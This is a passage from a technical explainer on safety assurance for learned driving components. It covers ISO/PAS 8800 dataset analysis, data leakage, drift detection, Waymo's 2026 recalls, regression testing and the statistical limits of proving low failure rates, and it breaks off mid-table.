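The best time to name the groups that need separate miss rates is during scoping, because the test set must include enough people from each group. For instance, the night dataset from European cities has only 68 labelled children, so missing one more child raises the children's miss rate by 1.5 percentage points.

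These studies tested research detectors on single pictures. A car can track a pedestrian over many frames and may also use radar, so its miss rate should be lower. The studies are better evidence of which groups are at risk than of how many people a particular car would fail to detect.

### Synthetic data that is too easy

Teams often fill gaps in their data with artificial examples, as Hawkins did for heavy rain. A detector trained this way may learn to cope with artificial rain but still fail in real rain. If the test pictures are artificial too, the team will not notice the failure.

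Tools that search for label errors are a measured example of this problem. Penquitt and colleagues report that these tools had performed well on datasets with artificial errors but struggled with the real errors in the four relabelled datasets. A likely reason is that labellers tend to miss small and faint objects, which are also hard to detect for the object detector the tools rely on. Artificial errors made by deleting boxes at random include many easy objects, so they are easier to find.

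Artificial fog could mislead a team in the same way. A simple formula can reduce contrast evenly across the picture, but real fog may come with wet lenses, headlight glare and dirty signs. Skoglund and colleagues say that a team has to validate the whole process that generates synthetic data and compare the results with real data. For example, the team could keep a few hundred real foggy pictures out of training and compare the detector's miss rates on real and artificial fog. If the rates differ widely, the team should not use the artificial pictures as evidence of safety.

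### Overfitting and misleading cues in training

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists remedies for overfitting, including stopping training early and penalising large weights. Developers usually decide when to stop by watching the score on the validation data. This fails if the validation pictures share accidental patterns with the training pictures. For example, if nearly all stop signs in both sets stand in front of a hedge, a detector that relies on hedges will score well in validation but miss a sign in front of a brick wall.

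Khoshkdahan and colleagues' results suggest that pedestrian detectors rely heavily on legs. Hiding an ankle raised the miss rate by about 23 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for hiding the nose. The miss rate was also 6.8 points higher for people with their legs together, a common stance when waiting at the kerb, than for people with bent or spread legs.

This is indirect evidence, because people with hidden ankles usually have other body parts hidden too. A cleaner test would cover only the legs in a picture, then cover an equal area elsewhere on the body and compare the results. A team could do this during testing, and do the same with the background of a stop sign.

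Further training can reduce one weakness and make another worse. Khoshkdahan and colleagues trained the small YOLOv12 model further on CityPersons. At a threshold of 0.75, the difference in miss rates between people with their legs together and others fell from 12.6 to 6.8 percentage points, but the difference between side and back views rose from 7.7 to 11.5. A development team that corrects one weakness therefore has to measure all the groups again.

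### Test data that the model has already seen

Data leakage can conceal overfitting. Suppose a team films 200 stop signs, takes 50 frames of each and puts a random 20% of the frames in the test set. Each sign will have about 40 frames in training and 10 in testing, so a detector that has memorised those 200 signs will score well even if it cannot recognise a new one.

Keeping all the frames from one drive in the same set may not be enough. Abbaspour and colleagues review a study of models that draw road maps from sensor data. The study used nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two driving datasets that often contain the same places in both the training and test data. When the researchers used separate areas for training and testing, performance dropped significantly, and some earlier conclusions about which designs work best became doubtful. Their review does not give the size of the drop, and a map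 model may benefit more than a sign detector from being tested on streets in its training data.

For the stop-sign detector, a safer approach is to divide the pictures by place before training begins. Software can also search for near-copies. Researchers have used perceptual hashes, short codes that are similar for pictures that look alike, to find possible leakage in the driving datasets KITTI and Cirrus.

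Artificial weather is a less obvious source of leakage. Hawkins creates some of the verification pictures by adding effects such as fog to existing ones. If the original was in the training data, the detector was trained on the same sign, street and camera angle, and only the fog is new. Having independent people build the verification set does not prevent this unless they also use originals that were not in the training data.

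A test set can be too similar to the training data even if it contains no copies of it. If both come from the same city in the same summer, the test score does not show how the detector will perform elsewhere. Abbaspour and colleagues also count this as a lack of independence.

### Dataset safety analysis in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to look for such problems systematically. Its clause on data sets out a reference lifecycle for datasets, which Abbaspour and colleagues describe as a V-model. In a V-model, engineers check each stage of the work against the requirements it was meant to meet. The lifecycle has six parts:

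1. **Requirements.** The team states what the data must contain, such as stop signs in fog at various distances.
2. **Design.** It plans where to film, which pictures to generate and how to divide them into sets.
3. **Implementation.** It collects, generates and labels the pictures.
4. **Verification.** It checks that the dataset meets the stated requirements.
5. **Validation.** It checks that the dataset is suitable for its purpose.
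6. **Maintenance.** It updates the data as roads, signs and requirements change.

Developers carry out a safety analysis during the first three parts. According to Hawkins, the analysis must identify possible insufficiencies in the dataset and their root causes, and determine whether they could lead to a violation of an AI safety requirement. The dataset requirements must then include measures to prevent or reduce these insufficiencies, and each must be traceable to an AI safety requirement.

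Nine properties guide the search: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Completeness, for instance, means that the data and their descriptions cover the whole input space, including dangerous situations and plausible disturbances. For the stop-sign detector, an analysis might produce rows like these:

| Property | Insufficiency | Possible root cause | Measure |
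|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | No pictures of fog at night | The requirements list fog and darkness separately | Require pictures of the combination |
| Correctness | Faint signs have no boxes | The company pays labellers per picture | Pay for a second search of foggy pictures |
| Independence | The same junctions are in the training and test data | The team divided the data by drive | Divide the data by place |
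| Representativeness | Most signs come from one city | All the camera cars are based there | Plan routes in other regions |

The root-cause column makes the analysis more useful than a quality check at the end. A team that only adds boxes to the faint signs will have the same problem with its next batch of pictures, because the labellers will still earn more by working quickly.

Abbaspour and colleagues suggest guide words and STPA for analysing dataset requirements and design, and FMEA and fault trees for design and implementation. Their verification examples show how little a formal check may prove. One requirement calls for at least 10,000 pictures, all annotated. A set of 11,000 pictures with 9,500 annotated fails, as it should. But a picture with five pedestrians and boxes around only four would probably count as annotated, so the check could miss the kind of error that was so common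 in KITTI.

Another requirement limits the pedestrian samples to people who are at most 70% hidden. The check correctly accepts 70.0% and rejects 70.1%. It matters more whether 70% is the right limit, since cars will also meet people who are 80% hidden. Answering that requires tracing the limit back to a hazard.

The paper also rates how well published datasets address the nine properties. It lists correctness as explicitly addressed in KITTI, the dataset in which at least 18% of the pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate. Both can be true because a dataset's creators can describe the steps they took to make labels correct even if many labels are still wrong. An assessor should therefore ask for a measured error rate as well as a description of the labelling process.

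### The battery case study

Most of this evidence comes from cameras, but ISO/PAS 8800 also covers other learned components. For example, Skoglund and colleagues at the Swedish research institute RISE used ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262 to assess a model that estimates battery charge. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment.

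They first divided the work between the two standards. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and the trained model. ISO 26262 covers the rest of the function, including the simple monitor that can block the model's output, as well as conventional pre-processing software, even when that software is part of the AI system. They did not need ISO 21448 because the function has no complex sensors such as cameras.

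Skoglund and colleagues treated the model as a sensor and started with the failure modes that ISO 26262 lists for sensors: values out of range, constant offsets, values stuck within the normal range, and oscillation. They also asked whether the training data are relevant and representative, and whether the data will still be valid after years of use. Their experiments then examined how the model responds to faulty inputs.

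The researchers used an existing neural network that estimates a battery's charge from 300 successive readings of voltage, current and temperature. The software scales each reading to between 0 and 1 and stores it as 64 bits. In each experiment, they held one bit of one input at 0 or 1 throughout a discharge and compared the model's estimates with those it made from the correct data. They left out the first two bits because changing them could crash the program. With 62 bits, three inputs and two types of fault, there are 372 combinations.

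Voltage faults caused the largest errors in the model's estimates, followed by current and then temperature faults. The size of an input error did not reliably predict the size of the error in the estimate. For example, holding a bit at 0 distorted the temperature data more than the other inputs but changed the estimates least.

The effect of a fault also depended on how full the battery was. Holding the eleventh bit of the voltage at 1 had no effect at first, because that bit was already 1. Below about 44% charge, the scaled voltage fell under 0.5 and the bit should have been 0, so the fault began to change the value. A scaled voltage of 0.4, for example, would become 1.6. A test on a nearly full battery would have missed this fault.

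A simple range check would catch that example, because 1.6 is above the permitted maximum of 1. But it can miss some faults that hold a bit at 0. For example, holding the third bit at 0 turns 0.9 into a number that is effectively 0, which is still within the range. The monitor would need another way to recognise that the reading is implausible, such as comparing it with the other sensors.

The study is a useful demonstration of the method but weak evidence about the safety of such a battery. The training data came from only six discharge cycles and included no charging, which is when an underestimate becomes dangerous. The study used a model with room-temperature data. It also measured the size of the errors but not their direction, so a 10% overestimate counts the same as a 10% underestimate. This is another metric that doesn't measure what matters for safety, since underestimates cause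 the worst hazard.

The experiments did not address the two questions about training data, and Skoglund and colleagues had not yet tested the monitor. The monitor relies on voltage and temperature, and faults in voltage misled the model most. If the monitor and the model read the same faulty voltage signal, the monitor may accept the model's wrong estimate, so a test of the monitor should inject faults before the signal splits between them.

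## Hazards in operation and after a change

A detector built with carefully labeled data and an independent test set can still become unsafe after release, because roads and traffic laws change. Updating the model to account for those changes can also introduce new mistakes. Engineers therefore keep the hazard log open for as long as the cars are in service.

### Data drift and concept drift

Suppose the company running the automated cars expands to a city where many stop signs have flashing lights around the rim. The signs mean the same as elsewhere, but few training pictures showed signs like these, so the detector may miss more of them. This is data drift, because only the inputs have changed.

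Concept drift can come from a change in the law. Suppose the team trained the detector to ignore hand-held stop signs at roadworks because drivers did not have to obey them. If a new law makes those signs binding, the correct answer for the same picture changes from "no stop sign" to "stop sign". *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023), a proposal for driverless trains, lists new laws, changed surroundings and anomalies noticed in operation among the reasons to retrain a model.

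The easiest way to look for drift is to compare recent inputs with older ones. For example, software could measure the contrast of 10,000 pictures from the time of release and 10,000 from last week. For every level of contrast, it calculates the share of pictures below that level in each sample, then takes the largest difference between the two shares. Under the standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a difference above about 1.9 percentage points is statistically significant for samples of this size.

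Such a test can miss a dangerous change. Suppose fog becomes three times as common, rising from 0.1% to 0.3% of pictures. This can shift the shares by at most 0.2 percentage points, far too little to trigger an alarm. If the cars pass 100,000 signs a week and the detector misses 40% of those in fog, the misses in fog rise from 40 to 120. If the detector also misses 4% of clear signs, the overall miss rate rises only from 4.04% to 4.11%.

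The same test can also produce false alarms. Shorter autumn days could increase the share of pictures below a given contrast level from 30% to 35%, a highly statistically significant change, even though the detector may work well at dusk. Neighbouring frames make false alarms more likely because they are nearly identical, but the test treats them as independent.

Concept drift may not change the inputs, since a hand-held sign looks the same before and after the law changes. Monitoring outputs, such as the number of stop signs reported per 100 kilometres, does not help if the detector keeps ignoring those signs. The team needs people to label recent pictures under the current rules and compare their labels with the detector's. Cars can also report each place where the stored map has a stop sign and the detector finds none, but this does not work for signs newer than the map.

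It is more useful to monitor each condition in the hazard log separately, for instance by labelling 300 foggy approaches to stop signs every month. If a test that takes less work raises an alarm, the team then measures the miss rate and retrains the detector only if misses have increased.

### From a field event to a new release

Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers measures during operation: planning, field data collection, the evaluation of risks found in the field, countermeasures, and finally retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment. The standard also includes periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, which gives a team a reason to review its safety case even when no car has made a noticeable mistake.

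Suppose a car drives past a temporary stop sign at roadworks. With illustrative details, the event could go through the table like this:

| Step | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Event | Saves the video and records the place, the weather and the software version |
| Triggering condition | Finds that the sign stood at knee height, partly behind a cone |
| Hazard log | Adds "low temporary signs" as a cause to the row "car enters junction without stopping" |
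| Countermeasure | Keeps the cars off streets with registered roadworks |
| New data | Collects pictures of low signs in several cities and divides them by place |
| Retraining | Trains a new version on the old and new pictures |
| Revalidation | Tests complete approaches to low signs, then repeats all earlier tests |
| Reapproval and release | Updates the assurance argument, and sends the new version to a few cars before the rest |

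The team revises an existing row because that row already describes the car's behaviour. If the car had stopped on a railway crossing after detecting a sign that was not there, the team would probably need a new row with its own ratings. The revised row keeps the same ASIL because a HARA does not consider how often the detector fails. But the event may show that the detector misses more signs than permitted.

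The countermeasure comes before retraining because collecting and labelling pictures can take weeks. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, took this approach to flooded roads. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, Waymo reported that its cars could slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on faster roads. By 20 April 2026 Waymo had tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, while the final remedy was still in development. NHTSA required an amended report describing that remedy, which was the recall's equivalent of an open row.

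The flood case also shows why the team should find the cause of an event before ordering new data. The cars had detected the water, so training the detector on more pictures of floods might not have made them stop.

### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026, both before and after a software remedy. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), another of Waymo's filings, describes the spring events. Rivers (2026) gives the autumn count in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

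| Date in 2026 | What happened | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | Restricted freeway driving again, updated the software from 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
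| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | Included them in a November recall |
| 9 November | Three more closed-lane incidents | Stopped freeway rides nationwide after California's ban |

Waymo said that in the May events the driving system may have failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The June software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one.

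In November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. That same week, another Waymo car appeared to try to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. A DMV spokesman quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incidents came after the corrective actions that followed the May events. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, although the order covered only California.

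*Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes two recalls that Waymo filed on 19 November. One concerned hand signals from police and other emergency staff at intersections. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, and Waymo had already completed the software update on 6 November. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. It still had no final fix at the end of the month, and Waymo's interim measure is to keep the cars off freeways. Each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

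Waymo's own hazard log is not part of these filings. The following row is a reconstruction from the public accounts, with illustrative ratings:

| Field | Reconstructed entry |
|---|---|
| System hazard | Car drives at speed in a freeway lane closed for construction |
| Possible harm | Car hits a worker or a construction vehicle |
| HARA rating | S3, E3, C3: ASIL C |
| Functional insufficiencies | Car does not recognise the closure; car gives priority to avoiding other hazards |
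| Triggering conditions | Ramp closure signs; a line of cones with gaps wide enough for a car |
| Measures | June software update; data on planned closures; remote assistance; no freeway driving |
| Status | Open, with the final fix in development |

Waymo must have recognised this hazard by April, so a missing row does not explain the November events. The evidence for closing the row is more likely to have been weak. Waymo's filing of 2 July describes what the new software does but includes no test results. An assessor would have asked how many closures of each kind the cars had met in testing and how many they had entered. Eleven incidents in under six weeks show that the June measures were insufficient, but nobody can calculate whether the rate had fallen since May without knowing how many closures the cars passed.

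The row's wording may also have been too narrow. The June update improved the response to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. That condition may not have applied when patrol cars were holding back traffic in November. A broader row, such as "car enters a part of the road that people have closed", would cover cones, police vehicles and an officer's raised hand. The team would still need to list separate causes under it, because a fix for cones may not help with hand signals.

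Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). Rivers mentions another company figure, 95% fewer serious crashes. If these figures also hold on freeways, the restriction puts some passengers at greater risk, because they will travel with human drivers instead.

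But an average over all driving is a poor measure of one rare hazard, and the 82% figure covers a period that ended before the autumn incidents. Nobody reported a collision or injury in the eleven closed-lane events, so they would not have added to the crash count anyway. The lack of reported collisions is weak evidence of safety. If a car had a 24% chance of a collision each time it entered a closed lane, and the entries were independent, there would still be a 5% chance of eleven entries without one.

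### Why retraining differs from a patch

A conventional software patch changes particular lines of code. It can have side effects, but engineers can compare the old and new lines and trace which functions use them. Retraining can change every weight in a network at once. If a team adds 3,000 pictures of low temporary signs to a detector's training data, retraining adjusts the weights that the detector also uses for ordinary signs, and nobody can tell from the new weights which ordinary signs it will now miss.

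Other software may also depend on the old behaviour. Waymo's problem with school buses, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), began with a release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how the driving system predicted other road users' behaviour. The system already had a feature to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. With the new predictions, the feature sometimes classified a car waiting behind a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The feature had not caused this before the release.

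Waymo does not say whether the new prediction method came from retraining or rewritten code, so this is evidence about changes to a driving system in general. It still illustrates why testing only the changed component is not enough. The predictions could have become more accurate on average and still triggered the wrong response at a school bus.

Field monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September, a few days after Waymo had sent the release to most of its cars. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first event. Waymo recorded 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA is now reviewing whether the fix corrected the defect, because most of the incidents occurred after Waymo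 said the update was complete.

### Regression tests and the railway proposal

Regression testing means repeating earlier tests after a change to check that what worked before still works. Comparing overall scores before and after the change is a poor way to do this for a learned component. Suppose the old detector finds 9,500 of 10,000 test signs and the new one finds 9,530. The new version could have found 130 signs that the old one missed and missed 100 that the old one found. If 60 of those 100 are faded signs, retraining has created a new weakness even though the overall score rose.

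The team should therefore list every sign that only the old version found and look for common features. The tests should also include each past field event, recorded as a complete approach, and should run on the whole driving system as well as the detector. Repeated use weakens a test set, so a team that retrains every month needs a steady supply of new test pictures from new places.

Zeller and colleagues, at Siemens, propose a way to combine frequent updates with safety assessment. Railway companies normally update safety-critical software at intervals of months or years because each reassessment takes so long. Under the proposal, which comes from a project on obstacle detection for a driverless regional train, every new model goes through the same sequence:

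1. Engineers test the model alone on a separate set of data.
2. They combine it with the other software and test both in simulation.
3. They repeat the tests on the train's real computers and sensors.
4. The model runs on a train in "shadow mode", where it processes real scenes but does not control the train.
5. The model controls the train in field tests.
6. Independent assessors review the safety case before release.
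7. In service, monitors look for drift and unfamiliar situations, and the data go into the next version.

The safety case takes the form of a diagram that connects claims to evidence. Each stage adds evidence to it, so engineers do not have to write a new case for every update. This should save time, although assessors still have to decide which old evidence remains valid for a model with new weights.

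Shadow mode would suit the stop-sign detector. The old and new versions could process the same video, and people would review only the signs on which the versions disagree. The method cannot reveal signs that both versions miss, so the team would also need the map or human labels. Shadow mode is less informative for software that makes driving decisions, because braking changes what happens next and a model in shadow mode never brakes the car.

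Zeller and colleagues outline their proposal without results from a working train, and they list automating several stages as an unsolved challenge. Under the proposal, a train that meets a situation its developers did not anticipate can switch to a safe state, which will often mean stopping. This is harder to apply to cars, because a car that stops in a freeway lane may cause a collision.

### Legal duties after release

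Three laws have explicit rules on how AI in products may change or how companies must manage its risks over time:

| Law | Duty or permission | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of high-risk AI must keep their risk management up to date throughout the system's lifecycle | Postponed to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Manufacturers must assess hazards from the foreseeable evolution of self-evolving machines | Due to apply from 20 January 2027 |
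| US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, section 515C | Manufacturers may make changes to a medical device under a plan approved in advance | In force since December 2022 |

Article 9 describes risk management as a continuous, iterative process with regular reviews. Providers must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and evaluate further risks that appear in data collected after the system goes on the market. In effect, an event in operation must be able to trigger a revision of the hazard table. The earlier of the two dates applies to listed uses such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) explains that the postponement came with the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026.

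The AI Act also requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. Providers therefore have a strong incentive to describe future retraining before release.

The Machinery Regulation covers machines such as factory robots. If a robot's behaviour can evolve in use, the manufacturer must consider the foreseeable hazards of that evolution before selling the robot. An outside body must also assess safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partially self-evolving behaviour. It is less clear how "self-evolving" applies to a model that the manufacturer trains once and freezes before sale.

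The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls an advance plan for changes a predetermined change control plan. Its nonbinding final guidance, from December 2024, recommends three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a sepsis warning system could plan to retrain it every year on data from new hospitals, provided it still detected at least 90% of cases in each hospital. An update that met the plan would not need a new submission to the FDA. An update that failed the 90% criterion, or extended the system to adults when the plan covered only infants, would fall outside the plan.

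None of the three laws directly governs the stop-sign detector. The FDA regulates medical devices, and the Machinery Regulation excludes cars. The AI Act leaves type-approved cars to vehicle law, although the EU must take requirements such as Article 9 into account when it writes new vehicle rules. After release, the detector is covered by rules such as UN Regulation 156, which requires carmakers to have a process for checking whether a software update affects safety or the car's type approval.

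In the United States, federal recall law requires manufacturers to report safety defects and describe the remedy. California also requires permits for driverless cars. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the updated rules broaden data reporting, and an operator can lose its permit if its cars enter an area closed for a public safety incident. These powers let a regulator impose a countermeasure while the company is still looking for a fix. For example, the restriction on Waymo's freeway driving in California remains until the company shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem.

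## Where the tables fail for learned behaviour

Better testing of Waymo's June 2026 update might have kept its cars out of closed freeway lanes that autumn. But a hazard table for a learned component has weaknesses even when competent engineers fill in every row and keep it up to date. These weaknesses concern the definition of correct behaviour, hazards that nobody imagined, causes that interact, failure rates too low to measure, and models that a carmaker buys without seeing how they were trained.

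### No written definition of a pedestrian

A row in a hazard table usually describes a deviation from intended behaviour. Analysts can apply the guide words "no" or "too late" to a pressure valve because a document states when the valve must open. Nobody has such a document for "recognise a pedestrian". It would have to include people in wheelchairs, behind umbrellas and lying in the road, and exclude shop-window dummies and faces on posters.

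The committee behind TR 5469 describes five problems with verifying components that learn from data. The right-hand column applies them to hazard tables.

| Problem | Consequence for a hazard table |
|---|---|
| No specification exists before training | Engineers cannot trace a row to one statement of what the component must do |
| Behaviours are not separable | A measure against one hazard can affect another |
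| Tests cover little of the input space | A component can pass every planned test with most kinds of picture untried |
| Outputs seem unpredictable | A right answer for one picture is weak evidence about a similar one |
| The world drifts away from the training data | The evidence that closed a row goes out of date |

Test coverage is a problem for neural networks because they are structured differently from conventional software, in which the parts of the program roughly match the parts of the problem. The rule that a train must not leave with its doors open usually corresponds to a few lines of code, so a tester can check the rule and the lines together. A neural network has no identifiable part for "pedestrian in a wheelchair", so a tester can only try pictures of one.

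A vague goal also makes measurements ambiguous. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 clear pedestrians and 200 borderline cases, such as people on kick scooters. If the detector misses 100 of the clear cases and 150 of the borderline ones, its miss rate is 1% or about 2.5%, depending on whether the borderline cases count as pedestrians.

However, this objection applies much less to system hazards than to the detector. The hazard "car hits a person" can be defined without describing what people look like in a picture, and a court would have little trouble deciding whether it had happened. The missing definition matters in the rows about the learned component, where somebody has to decide whether an output was wrong.

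The best reply is to replace the definition with scenarios and labelled examples. The committee behind TR 5469 suggests four questions that link test data to the HARA:

1. Does every safety-relevant scenario in the HARA have matching data?
2. Do the data cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause each risk?
3. Are there enough examples, and are they diverse enough?
4. Do the results stay the same under changes that a person would consider unimportant?

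For a car that fails to stop at a pedestrian crossing, the variations would include wheelchairs, umbrellas and darkness. An unimportant change might be a red coat instead of a blue one. Such requirements work well for cases that somebody has thought of, but "all reasonable variations" is as hard to define as "pedestrian". The National Academies suggest having several teams write the requirements independently, and treating good agreement between them as a sign that the requirements are valid. Comparing the teams' requirements would reveal that one team had left out wheelchairs if another had listed them, but it wouldn't reveal a case that every team forgot.

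### Hazards that nobody thought of

ISO 21448 addresses forgotten cases by dividing driving scenarios in two ways: whether the developers know about them, and whether they are hazardous. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), a study of software that plans a car's path, describes the goal as reducing the number of hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. For the stop-sign detector, the four combinations might look like this:

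| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | On a clear day, the detector finds the sign | In fog, the detector misses the sign |
| Unknown | Nobody has considered signs covered in pollen, but the detector finds them | Nobody has considered knee-high temporary signs, and the detector misses them |

Nobody can give a current example of an unknown hazard, because writing it down makes it known. The knee-high sign belongs in the bottom row of unknown hazards only until a car drives past one and the team investigates.

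Engineers therefore explore to turn unknown scenarios into known ones, and they change the design or the ODD so that known scenarios stop being hazardous. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises how the standard treats known and unknown scenarios. For known scenarios, engineers mainly test the components and the complete system. For unknown ones, the recommended methods include exploring real traffic and testing a fleet over a long period. The results must show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable.

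Random driving on ordinary roads partly measures the risk from scenarios that nobody can name. Test cars meet these scenarios about as often as customers will, and the team can count failures it didn't predict.

The team can also estimate how incomplete its list of causes is. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of causes seen exactly once by the number of events so far, which gives the approximate share of future events that will have a new cause. If a fleet has missed 200 signs and 12 of the causes have appeared only once, about 6% of future misses will have a cause that isn't in the log. The estimate assumes that traffic and weather stay much the same, and it depends on how finely the team divides causes. It doesn't measure how severe the new events will be.

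Researchers have tried to find unknown hazards before cars encounter them on the road. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) covers work on generating unknown unsafe scenarios and on sampling combinations of features. Simulation can reveal that a detector fails when low sun, a wet road and a bent sign occur together, even if it handles each one alone. But it can't reveal hazards from conditions nobody has modelled, such as pollen.

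Another option is to let the car recognise unfamiliar situations itself. The National Academies want every learned component to have a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is too unfamiliar to process reliably. They also explain that such detectors can fail because a network learns only the features it needs for its training task. If every stop sign in the training pictures stood on a post, training did not require the network to learn what holds a sign up, so the detector may not raise an alarm for a sign lying on the back of a lorry.

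Testing a novelty detector is also difficult because a team that collects unfamiliar objects will usually want to train on them. The team can keep some back for testing, but the result is valid only if they are representative of the unfamiliar objects the system will encounter after release. According to the National Academies, nobody can check that assumption before release. Exploration and novelty detection can shrink the unknown part, but they are most likely to miss rare and severe hazards.

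### Fixes that interfere with each other

Engineers usually design the measures in a hazard table so that they don't interfere with each other, and can then verify each one separately. This doesn't work when the measure is extra training data. TR 5469 points out that nobody can be certain how data added for one risk will influence the model, and that the same data can weaken measures against other risks.

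The causes are just as hard to separate. Schnitzer and colleagues traced one kind of error in pedestrian detection to several possible causes in the data and the model design. For the fogged stop sign, suppose a team suspects the labels, the loss function and the camera, and the detector misses 40% of fogged signs. With illustrative numbers, the team tries each remedy:

| Change | Fogged signs missed |
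|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Correct the labels | 30% |
| Change the loss function | 35% |
| Use a sharper camera | 38% |
| All three | 10% |

Separately, the three remedies bring improvements of 10, 5 and 2 percentage points, or 17 in total, but together they bring 30. A team that judged each row by itself might reject the camera as a waste of money, although it could be very useful once the labels include the faint signs it makes visible. A team could test all eight combinations of three remedies, but ten remedies have 1,024 combinations, each of which may require retraining.

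The committee warns that resilience to attacks can also conflict with functional safety. An attacker can make a model misread a sign by putting stickers on it, and developers can train the model on such attacks. Suppose this training raises detection of stickered signs from 60% to 85% but lowers detection of ordinary signs from 99% to 98%. If 100 of every million signs have stickers, the detector misses 25 fewer stickered signs and about 10,000 more ordinary ones per million. The table's row for attacks would show an improvement even though the car misses far more signs overall.

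Defences against attacks are also far from complete. The National Academies reported in 2025 that models had not scored much above 70% on RobustBench, which tests image classification under attack.

Measures do not always interfere with each other, though. Shifting and rotating the training images can improve a model's accuracy and often makes it more robust as well. Regression tests with a minimum result for each scenario can reveal a conflict but not resolve it. If the measures in two rows keep conflicting, the team can move one of them out of the model. For example, retraining the detector does not degrade a stored map of stop signs.

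### Thirty million hours without a failure

Readers may take the SIL in a hazard table for a measured failure rate. Measuring such a rate for a learned component would take an enormous amount of driving. Suppose a car fails dangerously at a constant rate of *r* per hour, and its failures are independent. The chance that it drives for *T* hours without a failure is e^(−rT). For 95% confidence that the rate is below *r*, the test has to be so long that a car with that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing:

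e^(−rT) = 0.05, so T = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

For a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3, this comes to 30 million hours. Betschinske and colleagues show that an annex of ISO 21448 uses the same formula for test distances. The right-hand column assumes 1,000 cars that each drive for ten hours a day:

| Rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 | 1 month |
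| 10⁻⁶ per hour | 3 million | 10 months |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million | 8 years |
| 10⁻⁸ per hour | 300 million | 82 years |

If the team decides in advance to allow one failure, the test for 10⁻⁷ grows to 47 million hours. The team can't plan a test of 30 million hours and then extend it after seeing a failure, because that gives an unsafe car a second chance to pass. A car exactly at the limit would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

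These numbers are large, but some are now within reach. *Certified Control* (2021) compared the 20 million miles Waymo had driven at the time with the 275 million needed to show that driverless cars cause fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. By the end of June 2026, according to Fortune, Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles. Those miles would all count under the formula only if none had ended in a death and the cars and their surroundings had stayed the same throughout. Showing that a car is ten times safer than a human driver would take 2.75 billion miles.

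**Independence.** Misses can cluster across signs as well as across the frames of one sign. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models this with the probability that one failure follows another. Suppose a detector misses one sign in 1,000 on average. If its misses are independent, it has a 5% chance of detecting all 3,000 signs in a test. If each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, as might happen on a foggy day, the misses come in runs of about ten and, by the paper's formula, that chance rises to 74%. The team would then need about ten times as many signs for the same assurance.

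**Changed versions.** A new version of the software raises the question of whether the old miles still count. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how the answer depends on what an assessor already believes. The claim is that the car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, with 95% confidence:

| Starting point | Fatality-free miles needed |
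|---|---|
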